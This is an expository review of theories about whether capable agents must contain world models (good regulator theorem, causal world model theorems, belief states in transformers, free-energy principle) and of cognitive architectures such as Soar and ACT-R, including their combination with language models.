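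When a model gave the wrong count, Ait Hou and colleagues could still use a probe to recover the right one from its activations 85 to 96 per cent of the time, which suggests that the error arose late, as the model produced its answer. They then tried to correct such errors by reversing and halving the output of one late layer. This fixed 20 to 25 per cent of the errors on odd-length lists in two Qwen models, but only about 5 per cent in Google's Gemma, which makes the same odd-to-even mistake.

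## General theories of agents

Rational analysis predicts what a mind will do from the problem it faces, but does not specify how the mind works internally. Some theorists try to prove that any system that acts well, or that merely survives, must have a certain internal structure. If they succeed, we can know something about the inside of an animal, a person or a machine before we examine it. The proposed structure is usually a world model, an internal model that a system can use to predict what its environment will do, including in response to its own actions.

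### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early attempt comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to have proved that good control requires a model. They concluded that a brain must model its environment to the extent that it succeeds in keeping its owner alive efficiently.

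Their set-up has three parts. A system is in some state, a regulator responds with an action, and the two together determine an outcome. For a thermostat, the system is the weather, the action is heating or cooling, and the outcome is the temperature of the room. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the outcome varies as little as possible, which they measure by its entropy,

H = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

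where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same.

Suppose that cold, mild and hot days are equally common, and that the room reaches 20 °C if the thermostat heats on cold days, rests on mild days and cools on hot days. A thermostat that always does this has an entropy of 0. One that tosses a coin on cold days between heating and resting leaves the room too cold one day in six, which gives an entropy of 0.65. The proof generalises this comparison:

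1. Suppose that in some state of the system the regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes.
2. It could instead always take the action whose outcome is already more common overall. The outcomes would then vary less, so the original regulator was not the best.
3. The best regulator can therefore vary its action only where the outcome stays the same. This variation is unnecessary, and the simplest of the best regulators has none.
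4. The action of that regulator depends only on the state of the system.

The theorem proves no more than step 4. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because a fixed rule links its actions to the system's states. But *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* points out that the rule may assign the same action to every state. In a deep cellar that stays at 12 °C whatever the weather, the simplest good thermostat does nothing, and by this definition it is a model of the weather. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state directly, so it never has to infer it. The word "every" in their title is also too strong, since Conant and Ashby concede that needlessly complicated regulators can do just as well without being models.

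John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) gives conditions under which a regulator must store a model. For example, someone might hear a weather forecast in the morning and learn only later whether they have to choose clothes, plan a picnic or bet on rain. To remember as little as possible without making worse decisions, they should keep only the information that could matter for at least one of these tasks. The proof requires that information arrives in stages, and that the regulator makes the best possible decisions while storing as little as it can. The later tasks must also be varied enough that whenever two forecasts imply different probabilities for the weather, at least one task has a different best action.

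The regulator then stores information equivalent to the Bayesian posterior, the probability of each state of the system given the evidence. This information can take any form that someone could translate back into those probabilities. Real minds make mistakes and remember irrelevant things, so they meet Wentworth's conditions only roughly.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) makes far weaker assumptions but reaches a weaker conclusion. The paper defines a good regulator as an agent that, from some starting point, keeps itself and its environment within a set of acceptable states for ever. An observer can then interpret each of the agent's internal states as a belief about which states the environment might be in, and these beliefs change consistently as new input arrives. For example, a thermostat's "heating" state might stand for the belief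 that the room is below 22 °C.

But the beliefs may be trivial. The cellar thermostat has only one internal state, so the observer can attribute to it only the unchanging belief that conditions are acceptable. Virgo and colleagues add that such beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent, and that another observer might attribute different ones.

### What adaptable agents must know about causes

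More recent theorems assume an agent that can do more than control a single outcome. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent must have learned a causal model if it can make good decisions across a wide enough range of changes to its environment. A causal model predicts the effects of interventions as well as which things tend to occur together.

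In their set-up, the agent makes one decision and receives a score that depends on the decision and the environment. It must do well after every change of a certain type to the environment, such as fixing a variable at some value, and after random mixtures of these changes. The agent knows what has changed but cannot practise under the new conditions. The proof also assumes that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves, and that the decision does not alter the environment.

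An observer can then work out the causal model from the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent scores a point for guessing correctly whether a patient has an infection, and 80 per cent of patients do. It will guess "infected". Then suppose a randomly chosen fraction q of the patients receives a perfect cure before the guess. The probability of infection becomes 0.8 × (1 − q), which falls below a half once q passes 0.375. An observer who doesn't know the infection rate can raise q until the guess changes, then calculate the rate as 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8. Repeating this after giving every patient another drug would reveal how that drug changes the infection rate.

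Richens and Everitt proved that in almost every environment of this kind an observer can recover all the causal links and probabilities that affect the score. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, the recovered model will be slightly inaccurate and may miss weak links. They also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after such changes. The main limitation is that the theorem assumes an agent can cope with every such change, which no doctor in a hospital ward could do. They expect agents that adapt to fewer changes to need less causal knowledge.

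### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Another theorem concerns an agent that stays in one environment but has to pursue many goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent always sees the current one, and that it can eventually get from any state to any other. The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. A goal can have several steps in a fixed order, or offer a choice between such sequences. For every goal of up to n steps, the agent must satisfy

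P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success of the best possible agent),

where δ is its maximum failure rate compared with the best.

To recover the environment's probabilities, an observer gives the agent goals that contain a choice between two predictions. Suppose the observer wants to know how often pressing a lever opens a door:

1. The observer tells the agent to press the lever ten times. It will succeed if it takes one first action and the door then opens at most r times, or if it takes a different first action and the door opens more than r times.
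2. The agent's first action shows which option it thinks more likely.
3. The observer repeats this for different values of r and notes where the choice switches.

If the true probability is 0.7, the chance of at most six openings is 35 per cent and the chance of at most seven is 62 per cent. The best agent will therefore choose "more than r" up to r = 6 and "at most r" from r = 7 onwards. From a switch at seven, the observer can infer that the probability lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 presses, a switch at 70 narrows the range to about 0.694 to 0.704.

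For imperfect agents, Richens and colleagues proved that the error in the estimate P̂ of a true probability P satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a probability of 0.7 and a failure rate of 10 per cent, the error is at most 0.22 if the agent can handle goals of 11 steps, and at most 0.07 if it can handle goals of 101 steps. Even an agent that often fails must have accurate knowledge of the probabilities if its failure rate does not rise on very long goals. The exception is an agent that only ever pursues immediate results, which can choose perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

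Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered probabilities still had a low average error.

The theorem establishes that the environment's probabilities can be worked out from an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, which is a weaker claim than the word "contain" in the paper's title might suggest. A table listing the right action for every goal and situation would meet this condition, although it would do no planning and no part of it would look like a model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they proved a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

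The information must be somewhere in the agent, but the theorem doesn't show where. It also doesn't show that the agent represents the information, since there may be no internal state that carries it in a form the agent uses. Researchers still have to examine the agent's internals and intervene on them to answer these questions. The theorem's advantage is that an observer needs only the agent's choices, so the method could work on a model whose weights are private.

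### Agents that see only part of their environment

Most agents cannot see the whole state of their environment, and many choose partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases, provided that the failure rate is below a half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the two options could succeed half as often as the best agent without revealing anything.

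The extension even covers an agent that sees nothing, because the goals still refer to the hidden states. When it chooses an option, the agent has to know how likely the door is to open, even if it never finds out whether the door opened. After that choice it can act at random, because it has unlimited time. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it might not need to know the hidden environment, and that a penalty for taking longer might also make the result false.

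Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, instead tests agents with bets on what they will observe, and requires them to do well only on average. Regret here means the fraction by which an agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible chance. If two bets win with probabilities ½ + m and ½ − m, and the agent picks the worse one with probability w, then

regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

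Suppose that an event is 90 per cent likely after one series of observations and 10 per cent likely after another. Here m = 0.4, so the regret is 0.89w. An agent in the same internal state after both series would have to bet in the same way. If it chose the worse bet 30 per cent of the time after one, it would do so 70 per cent of the time after the other. Its average regret would be 0.44 whatever the split, so any agent with a lower average must have a memory that distinguishes the two series.

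This proves that a capable agent must remember certain things, but not that it knows how the hidden environment works, because different hidden mechanisms can produce identical observations. Cifuentes avoids this obstacle only by stating the goals in terms of hidden states. Nayebi also stresses that no theorem can prove an agent must keep distinctions its tasks never test.

### Belief states in transformers

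The memory in these theorems resembles what mathematicians call a belief state, the probabilities that an ideal observer would give to a process's hidden states after seeing its output so far. Imagine a machine that prints 1s and 0s. In hidden state A it prints a 1 with probability 0.8, and in hidden state B with probability 0.2. After each symbol it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. An observer who starts out thinking A and B equally likely would reason as follows:

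1. The machine prints a 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it was in state A is 0.8.
2. It may since have switched, so the probability that it is now in A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.
3. The probability that the next symbol is a 1 is therefore 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.64.

With two hidden states, every belief is a point on a line between "certainly A" and "certainly B". With three, it is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The beliefs an observer can reach may form an intricate pattern inside the triangle. For some processes this pattern is a fractal, with similar shapes at smaller and smaller scales.

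Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, trained a transformer to predict the next symbol from a process with three hidden states. The transformer received information about these states only through the symbols. The researchers recorded its residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, at every position for every possible input. A linear projection of these numbers onto a plane closely matched the fractal they had calculated in advance. Closer matches went with better predictions.

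In the two-state machine above, the probability of the next symbol determines the belief state, so a network that predicts well would carry this information anyway. A harder test uses processes in which two belief states can give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for later ones. Shai and colleagues found that transformers distinguish these belief states too, although they were trained only to predict the next symbol. As with a probe, finding the pattern in the activations does not prove that the network uses it.

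*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives a general formula for these belief states,

η(x) = η₀T(x) / (η₀T(x)**1**),

where η₀ is the starting belief, T(x) is a table of probabilities for producing the symbols x and moving between hidden states, and **1** is a column of ones, which adds up the entries. For the machine above, a single 1 turns the starting belief (0.5, 0.5) into (0.37, 0.13). Dividing by the sum, 0.5, gives (0.74, 0.26), as in step 2. The paper's title refers to its main finding, that transformers split such beliefs into separate parts.

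The same test is much harder on a large language model because ordinary text has no known set of hidden states. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search in Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of sparse autoencoder features whose activations filled a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. The researchers first checked the method on a transformer trained on a process with known hidden states. In Gemma they found 13 promising groups, but unrelated features can also fill a triangle by chance. If a triangle does represent beliefs, a position within it should help predict the text better than any single feature does. The researchers call their evidence preliminary.

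### The free-energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston starts from survival instead of success at tasks. A living thing has to stay within a narrow range of conditions, such as a body temperature near 37 °C, so what it senses must mostly be unsurprising for a creature of its kind. The surprise of an observation o is −ln p(o), where p(o) is the probability of that observation under the creature's model of its world. This is often too hard to calculate, because it means adding up every hidden cause that could have produced the observation. According to Friston's free-energy principle, living things behave as if they minimise a more manageable quantity,

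F = Σ q(s) ln[q(s) / p(o, s)] = D − ln p(o).

Here q(s) is the current belief about the hidden state s, and p(o, s) is the probability of the state and the observation together. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the belief is from the Bayesian posterior. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise, so the free energy F is never less than the surprise.

The printing machine provides a simple case. A and B start out equally likely, and the machine prints a 1, which has a probability of 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B. The joint probabilities are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If the observer keeps the original belief of 0.5 for each state,

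F = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.92.

If the observer moves to the correct posterior, 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B,

F = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69.

Moving the belief in A too far, to 0.95, raises it again to 0.79. The remaining 0.69 is the surprise, −ln 0.5, which no change of belief can reduce. So far, this is a standard method of Bayesian inference, related to the Bayesian models psychologists use for people's judgements.

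### Active inference

The central idea of active inference is that a creature can also reduce its surprise by changing what it observes. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems made up of humans and AI, explains it in Daniel Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. Suppose you predict that you will be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds. Your hand is empty, so the prediction is wrong. You could revise it, or pick up the cup and make it true. Kulveit says the idea that the brain predicts its sensory input is fairly uncontroversial in neuroscience, but the claim that the same machinery or equations also govern action is more disputed.

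Without a further assumption, a creature of this kind would only try to make its surroundings predictable, which it could do by sitting in a dark room. Friston answers that evolution fixes some expectations, which the literature calls "fixed priors". A cold animal cannot learn to expect to be cold, so it has to warm up. Kulveit suggests that people learn more specific expectations from these, such as that they will wear a sweater outside in cold weather, and that these expectations work as goals.

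Filan objects that beliefs should change to fit the world, whereas desires should lead us to change the world. Someone who expects to see a cup should not be satisfied by looking at a picture of one. Kulveit replies that the brain can start from the future state of holding the cup and infer which muscle positions would most likely lead to it. That explains how a prediction could produce a movement, but the theory still needs a rule for which errors a creature should correct by acting and which by changing its beliefs. Fixed priors provide that rule only for the expectations that evolution supplied.

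In *Predictive Minds* (2023), Kulveit and colleagues describe language models as unusual active-inference agents. During its main training, a model predicts text but has no influence on what comes next. Once people use it, its answers do affect the world, and some may end up in the training data of later models. But the model does not quickly perceive these effects, whereas a person who moves a hand sees it move at once. Kulveit and colleagues expected that faster feedback could make models more aware of themselves and more inclined to change the world to fit their predictions. Models that run commands and read the results now get such feedback while they work, so this expectation can be tested.

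### Whether the free-energy principle explains anything

Critics charge that the free energy principle is unfalsifiable. If an animal avoids a dark room, a theorist can say it had a prior expectation of light, and if it stays, that it expected darkness. Friston accepts that nobody could refute the principle itself, and compares it to the principle of stationary action, which physicists use to derive equations of motion. But researchers can test specific models built with the free energy principle, such as a proposed circuit that sends prediction errors from one brain area to another.

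This is a reasonable defence of the principle as a mathematical tool. But the principle fits every surviving system, so it cannot by itself show how any one of them works. When one of these models succeeds, the success supports that model's assumptions about the brain more than it supports the principle.

Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues raise a different objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates two other sets, so that anyone who knows the blanket's values learns nothing more about one set from the other. Statisticians use blankets to simplify calculations within a model. Friston and others also use them to mark the physical boundary between a creature and its environment, with the senses and muscles as the blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that this second use confuses a feature of the model with a feature of the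 world, because the mathematics alone cannot show that a boundary in the model is where an organism ends.

Friston, Maxwell Ramstead and Dalton Sakthivadivel replied in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022). They describe the principle as a scientist's model of systems that look as if they model their surroundings, so using it does not require anyone to mistake the map for the territory. That answers the charge of confusion, but if the inference is part of the scientist's description, the principle no longer establishes that a bacterium or a brain really performs it. Virgo and colleagues openly accept this consequence when they make the observer part of their theorem.

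Kulveit is also unsure whether the principle can explain as much as its supporters hope, but compares its untidy state to that of quantum mechanics in the 1920s, when physicists were still working out which formulations were equivalent.

### Doubts about agency itself

All these theories require someone to decide what the agent is. Conant and Ashby separate the regulator from the system before the proof begins, and Richens and colleagues give the agent its goals from outside. Some contributors to internet forums about AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) argue that the concept of agency is still unclear. In their view, existing theories describe how to pursue a given goal, but not what in a mind determines its effects on the world, or which parts of the mind would last if it could rewrite itself. They compare this to biology in 1900, when biologists had the theory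 of evolution but knew nothing of the networks through which genes regulate one another.

Others reply that decision theory, probability and computer science together already explain agency about as well as evolution and genetics explain life. They doubt that a short, complete theory exists for minds with limited time and memory, and think there may be no simpler account of what determines a mind's effects than of what determines an ecosystem's course. The sceptics answer that there is more reason to expect a general account of agents than of ecosystems, because an agent steers back towards a target after a disturbance and an ecosystem does not.

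They also disagree about how much this matters in practice. A programmer can write a provably correct program even though no method can check every possible program. Similarly, engineers might design one predictable mind without understanding minds in general. The sceptics think that even this would require knowing which of the mind's goals will survive as it learns and changes. The world-model theorems cannot supply that knowledge, because they hold the agent's policy fixed and establish only what the agent must already know.

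## Cognitive architectures

The world-model theorems establish what a capable agent must know, but not how it stores that knowledge or uses it from moment to moment. A cognitive architecture specifies these details as a program that uses the same memory systems, processes and timings for every task. To model a particular task, a researcher adds the knowledge it requires, runs the program and compares its behaviour with people's.

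### Newell's complaint

The demand for such programs came largely from Allen Newell, who worked on both psychology and AI at Carnegie Mellon University. Newell (1973), in *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, listed 59 phenomena psychologists had discovered, including the steady rise in response time with each extra digit in Saul Sternberg's memory experiment. He also listed 24 either-or questions they hoped to settle, such as whether mental processes happen one at a time or in parallel. Newell admired the experiments, but the questions never seemed to get settled, and he doubted that thirty more years of similar papers would add up to a science of the mind.

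His explanation was that people can do the same task in very different ways. If psychologists don't know which method someone used, they can always account for a result by proposing another method. Averaging over people who used different methods can also produce a pattern that none of them showed. Suppose ten people each learn a task in a single jump, from getting every answer wrong to getting every answer right, and a different person makes the jump on each of ten consecutive trials. The group's average rises by ten percentage points a trial, although nobody learned gradually.

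Newell thought psychologists were neglecting the control structure, which determines the order in which a mind carries out its basic operations. A programming language, for example, has operations such as addition and rules about which operation comes next. Psychologists had good models of memory stores, but without a control structure they could build a separate model around those stores for every task.

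Newell suggested three remedies. Psychologists could write complete programs that performed the task, study one complex task such as chess in full, or build a single program that performed many experimental tasks. He developed this last idea in his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*. The only models of human control processes he knew of in 1973 were production systems, which are sets of if-then rules. The two oldest and most widely used architectures, Soar and John Anderson's ACT-R, both use such rules. Newell developed Soar with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom in the early 1980s.

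### One decision in Soar

Soar keeps its goals and the current situation in a working memory, and its skills in a long-term memory of rules. It chooses among operators, which are either actions in the world (such as moving a robot forward) or steps in thought (such as adding two numbers). *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes how Soar makes each choice.

Suppose a Soar program has to measure out one litre of water with two unmarked jugs, which hold five litres and three litres. One decision goes as follows:

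1. Input: Soar adds what it perceives to working memory. Here, both jugs are empty.
2. Propose: all the rules that match the situation run at the same time. One of them proposes filling any jug that is not full, which gives two operators.
3. Compare: other rules add preferences, for instance that one operator is better than another.
4. Select: a fixed procedure combines the preferences and picks one operator.
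5. Apply: further rules carry out the operator by changing working memory, and Soar sends any commands to the outside world.

If the program has no rule for comparing the two operators, step 4 ends in a tie, which Soar treats as an impasse. Other impasses occur when no rule proposes an operator or when Soar has no rule for applying the operator it selected. In each case, Soar opens a substate, a separate workspace with the subgoal of resolving the impasse, and runs the same cycle there.

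In this substate, Soar can try each operator on an imagined pair of jugs. Filling the smaller jug first leads to the goal in four moves: fill it, pour it into the larger jug, fill it again, and pour until the larger jug is full, which leaves one litre in the smaller jug. Filling the larger jug first takes at least six moves. Soar therefore adds a preference for filling the smaller jug, makes the decision and deletes the substate.

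It then stores the solution through chunking. Soar traces back through the rules that produced the preference and finds the facts about the original situation that they depended on. These facts become the conditions of a new rule. The rule might be that if the goal is one litre and the five-litre and three-litre jugs are both empty, then filling the smaller jug is better. The next time Soar meets this situation, the rule prevents the tie. Laird reports that the current version of chunking guarantees that a new rule is faithful to the reasoning in the substate, though the rule can still be wrong if that reasoning was wrong.

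Soar creates a substate when it reaches an impasse, and it uses substates for several jobs, including breaking down tasks and planning. For example, a robot may select a broad operator such as "fetch" but have no rule for applying it. This causes an impasse, and the robot works out the smaller steps in a substate. While Soar plans, the original decision stays open, so if someone takes away one of the jugs and only one operator is left, Soar stops planning and selects it.

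### Memory and timing in ACT-R

Soar's developers mainly want to build capable AI agents, while ACT-R's want to model people. In *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, Anderson, Bothell and colleagues (2004) present ACT-R as an account of how the mind's separate modules work together. Its modules handle jobs such as seeing, moving the hands, keeping track of the goal and remembering facts. Each communicates with the rest through a buffer that can hold only one item.

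At every step, ACT-R finds the rules whose conditions match the contents of the buffers and runs one of them. That rule changes the buffers or sends a request to a module. If several rules match, ACT-R generally picks the one with the highest utility, a number that rises when using the rule leads to reward. According to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022), models of human behaviour in both architectures allow about 50 milliseconds to select and apply an action.

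ACT-R's most precise predictions concern memory. Every fact has a base-level memory activation,

B = ln(Σ tⱼ^(−d)),

where tⱼ is the number of seconds since the fact's jth use and d is the rate of decay, usually 0.5. The formula grew out of Anderson's rational analysis of memory, and B estimates the logarithm of the odds that someone will need the fact again.

For a fact used 10, 100 and 1,000 seconds ago, the three terms are 0.316, 0.100 and 0.032. They add up to 0.448, so B is about −0.80. A fact used only once, 1,000 seconds ago, has a B of about −3.45.

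The current context can also help. The total memory activation of fact i is

Aᵢ = Bᵢ + Σ WⱼSⱼᵢ,

where Wⱼ is the attention given to cue j, and Sⱼᵢ is the strength of the link between that cue and the fact. The chance of recall and the time it takes are

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A − τ)/s)) and T = F × e^(−A),

where τ is a threshold, s is the amount of random noise, and F converts memory activation into seconds. With a threshold of −2, noise of 0.4 and no helpful cues, the chance of recall is about 95 per cent for the first fact and 3 per cent for the second.

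If F is 0.4 seconds, recalling the first fact takes about 0.89 seconds. A model that uses one rule to request the fact and another to begin its answer would take about 0.99 seconds, plus the time needed to read the question and speak. If no fact reaches the threshold, the retrieval fails after F × e^(−τ), or about 3 seconds.

An experiment that Anderson published in 1974 shows how these equations make testable predictions. People learned sentences such as "A hippie is in the park", then had to recognise them. They took longer if they had learned other sentences about the hippie or the park. In ACT-R, this happens because a cue linked to more facts activates each of them less. The standard formula for the strength of each link is Sⱼᵢ = S − ln n, where S is a constant and n is the number of facts linked to the cue.

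Suppose the person and the place each receive half the attention. If the person appears in three sentences instead of one, memory activation falls by ½ ln 3, and recall takes √3, or about 1.7, times as long. If both appear in three sentences instead of one, recall takes three times as long.

People took about 1.11 seconds when the person and place each appeared in one sentence, and 1.36 seconds when each appeared in three. Tripling a recall time of about 0.12 seconds would account for the difference. The equations then predict 1.20 seconds when only one of the two appears in three sentences. People averaged 1.15 and 1.22 seconds in the two conditions of this kind. We had to use two of the measurements to set the model's timing, so only the others test its predictions.

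### The Common Model of Cognition

Soar and ACT-R have become more alike. Soar now retrieves facts using memory activation like ACT-R's, so a Soar agent that has recently dealt with money will tend to take "bank" to mean a financial institution. In 2017 Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom set out what these architectures and a third, Sigma, have in common. They called it a standard model of the mind, now known as the Common Model of Cognition.

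The model has five components, for perception, movement, working memory, skills and long-term facts. Apart from a direct link between perception and movement, they communicate only through working memory. The skills component selects one action at a time, and complex thought consists of many such steps, without extra modules for planning or language.

ACT-R and Soar still differ in their working memory. ACT-R has a fixed set of buffers, so a model often has to put intermediate results into long-term memory and retrieve them later. Soar's working memory has no size limit. Laird considers this perhaps the most fundamental difference, since it makes Soar better suited to building complex agents but less likely to reproduce the limits of human short-term memory.

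In 2021, Andrea Stocco and colleagues tested the Common Model against brain scans of 200 people doing seven kinds of task, including gambling, language and working memory. They matched each of the model's components to a brain region and used the model to predict which regions would influence which others. They did the same for six rival designs, three in which signals passed through a hierarchy of regions and three in which a central hub connected the rest. The Common Model fitted the data far better than any rival, both on each task and across all seven.

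In *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition*, Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues (2026) call this strong support for the model. It is good evidence for the proposed connections, because the same pattern did best on very different tasks. But each scan took most of a second, too slow to reveal steps of 50 milliseconds. The test also did not involve if-then rules or memory equations, so a different architecture with the same connections would have done equally well. The Common Model's three creators helped write the study, so a test by researchers who favour another design would be valuable.

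### How much the researcher supplies

The main objection to cognitive architectures is that people write most of their knowledge by hand. TacAir-Soar, a program from the 1990s that flew simulated military aircraft, has more than 8,000 rules and is still one of the two largest Soar systems. When such a program succeeds, it can be hard to tell how much of the success is due to the architecture and how much to the people who wrote the rules. *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016) adds that individual programs typically show only some of the abilities that the underlying architecture is supposed to have.

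Architectures can learn, but mostly from knowledge already in symbolic form. A Soar agent called Rosie has learned more than 60 games and puzzles from spoken or written instructions, often after a single lesson. But it can't handle unrestricted language and makes little progress without close human guidance. Soar has no built-in way to learn perceptual categories, such as what a cup looks like, from raw images. By contrast, Centaur outperformed specialised psychological models after training on millions of recorded choices.

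Laird rated Soar on 15 abilities that he considers important for a human-like agent. He counted eight as achieved, five as partly achieved and two (a sense of self and common-sense knowledge) as missing. He also wrote that a harsher judge might call many of the eight only partial, because using an ability in a few tasks doesn't show that the architecture has it in general.

Another objection is that ACT-R's predictions depend on adjustable parameters. *Activation of Chunks and Base-Level Learning* (2020) reports that the official ACT-R tutorial uses a threshold of −2 in one exercise, while *Run ACT-R Simulation*, an online guide to the software's settings, gives a default of 0. Raising the threshold from −2 to 0 would lower the chance of recalling the fact in our earlier calculation from 95 per cent to 12 per cent.

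Some of this freedom is harmless. If we add 2 to every memory activation, raise the threshold by 2 and multiply F by e², every prediction stays the same, so a different threshold does not necessarily mean a different theory. Researchers can also keep some parameters fixed. They use the same 50-millisecond step in every task, and the tutorial recommends a decay of 0.5 for most tasks.

Researchers can measure some of a model's parameters separately. Newell praised a 1969 thesis by Donald Dansereau, who modelled how people work out problems such as 17 × 638 in their heads. The model had at least half a dozen parameters, including the time needed to move a number into memory. Dansereau estimated them in separate small experiments instead of choosing the values that best fitted the multiplication times.

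Predicting individual response times makes the test harder. Because memory activation is noisy, the model predicts a distribution of recall times as well as an average. In our example, about half of the recalls should take between 0.6 and 1.4 seconds. *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood* (2024) explains how to calculate the probability of each response and its timing. Researchers can then score competing models on every trial, and a model that matches the average could still score badly.

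These replies largely answer the complaint about parameters, provided that researchers do keep the same values from one task to the next. They answer the complaint about hand-written rules less well, because an architecture doesn't determine which rules a person has learned. Newell accepted that several programs could perform the same task within one architecture, but he expected differences in their speed and memory use to show which one people were using.

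Architectures can be wrong in informative ways. Soar uses a new rule as soon as it learns it. In ACT-R, a new rule starts with a low utility and takes over only after the model has learned it repeatedly. To match how people improve with practice, researchers had to change Soar so that it also needed repetition. The original design had failed in a way that other researchers could check. But researchers who repair an architecture after each failure also need to make predictions that they don't revise afterwards.

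### Language models as parts of an architecture

Language models have much of what older cognitive architectures lack, including common-sense knowledge and a command of ordinary language. But by themselves they keep no record of earlier conversations and have no fixed procedure for pursuing a goal. Engineers therefore add software that stores information, runs tools and selects the model's next input. In 2023 Theodore Sumers and colleagues used concepts from cognitive architectures to describe the resulting systems, or agents. In their framework, CoALA, an agent has a working memory, long-term memories for events, facts and skills, and a cycle in which it proposes, evaluates and selects actions.

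Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, compared ten architectures with eight general software frameworks and 42 more specialised systems to see how closely modern agents match the older designs. Many of the old mechanisms had reappeared, often because engineers had independently arrived at similar solutions. But mechanisms with the same label could differ greatly. For example, a searchable store of past conversations and ACT-R's memory both supply old information, but an ordinary store lacks ACT-R's decay, recall times and competition between memories.

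*Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems* (2026) goes further by giving stored memories a score inspired by ACT-R,

B = log(n + 1) − d × log(Δt + 1) + βκ,

where n is the number of successful uses, Δt is the time since a relevant use, and βκ is a bonus for importance. If Δt is the time since the latest use, the score is the same for a memory used 10, 11 and 12 seconds ago as for one used 10, 100 and 1,000 seconds ago. ACT-R's formula gives them −0.10 and −0.80. The paper presents the score as an engineering approximation and does not claim that it works like human memory, so good results from it would not be evidence for ACT-R.

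Fan and Lan found that the systems they reviewed often lacked the combinations of mechanisms. For example, none combined identifying the type of impasse, solving it in a separate workspace and storing the solution as a rule. *CogRec* (2025), which they did not review, describes an agent that comes close by using Soar itself. The agent recommends products or other items to people. When its rules cannot settle a decision, Soar reaches an impasse and sends a description of it to a language model. Chunking then turns the model's advice into a permanent rule, so the agent doesn't have to ask again.

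### Having language models write the rules

A language model can also write Soar rules in place of a programmer. In *NL2GenSym*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this on 100 water-jug puzzles described in English. One model wrote the rules, Soar ran them, and another model then read the record of the run and suggested corrections. The researchers compared this method with basic hand-written rules and with asking a model for rules directly. They counted a run as a failure if it exceeded 500,000 decisions.

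| Source of the rules | Puzzles solved | Average decisions per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 84% | 27,019 |
| Gemini or Qwen, no example | 0% | none |
| Gemini, one example | 55% | 20,344 |
| Qwen, one example | 66% | 20,670 |
| Gemini, with feedback | 86% | 14 |
| Qwen, with feedback | 91% | 16 |

The shortest solutions took about eight decisions on average, so the best rules were efficient as well as correct. Most of the improvement came from Soar's feedback. When the researchers removed the model that suggested corrections, the success rate fell, and solutions again took more than 1,000 times the minimum number of decisions.

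The comparison with hand-written rules is less impressive, because those rules were deliberately simple and contained no strategy. Yuan and colleagues also gave the models material from Soar's official examples, which include several ways of solving water-jug puzzles. The experiment shows that language models can write working Soar programs when they can test them, but it doesn't show that they could do so for a problem without such examples.

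In a smaller test of translation between architectures, *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues, 2026), researchers asked two older versions of ChatGPT to translate a simple counting program. Over six attempts in each direction, the initial rate of syntax errors was 67 per cent from ACT-R to Soar and 72 per cent from Soar to ACT-R. The researchers report that every translation worked after two rounds of correction, though the averages they give are higher, at 2.5 and 2.2 rounds. People guided those corrections, so the final success rate doesn't measure what the language models could do alone.

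If a program's rules are explicit, researchers may be able to prove that it has certain properties. They can use a model checker, which is software that examines the states a program can reach and tests whether a stated property always holds. For example, one of the small programs in *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* eats when hungry, drinks when thirsty, and eats first if it is both. It stops after at most two actions from each of the only four combinations of hunger and thirst.

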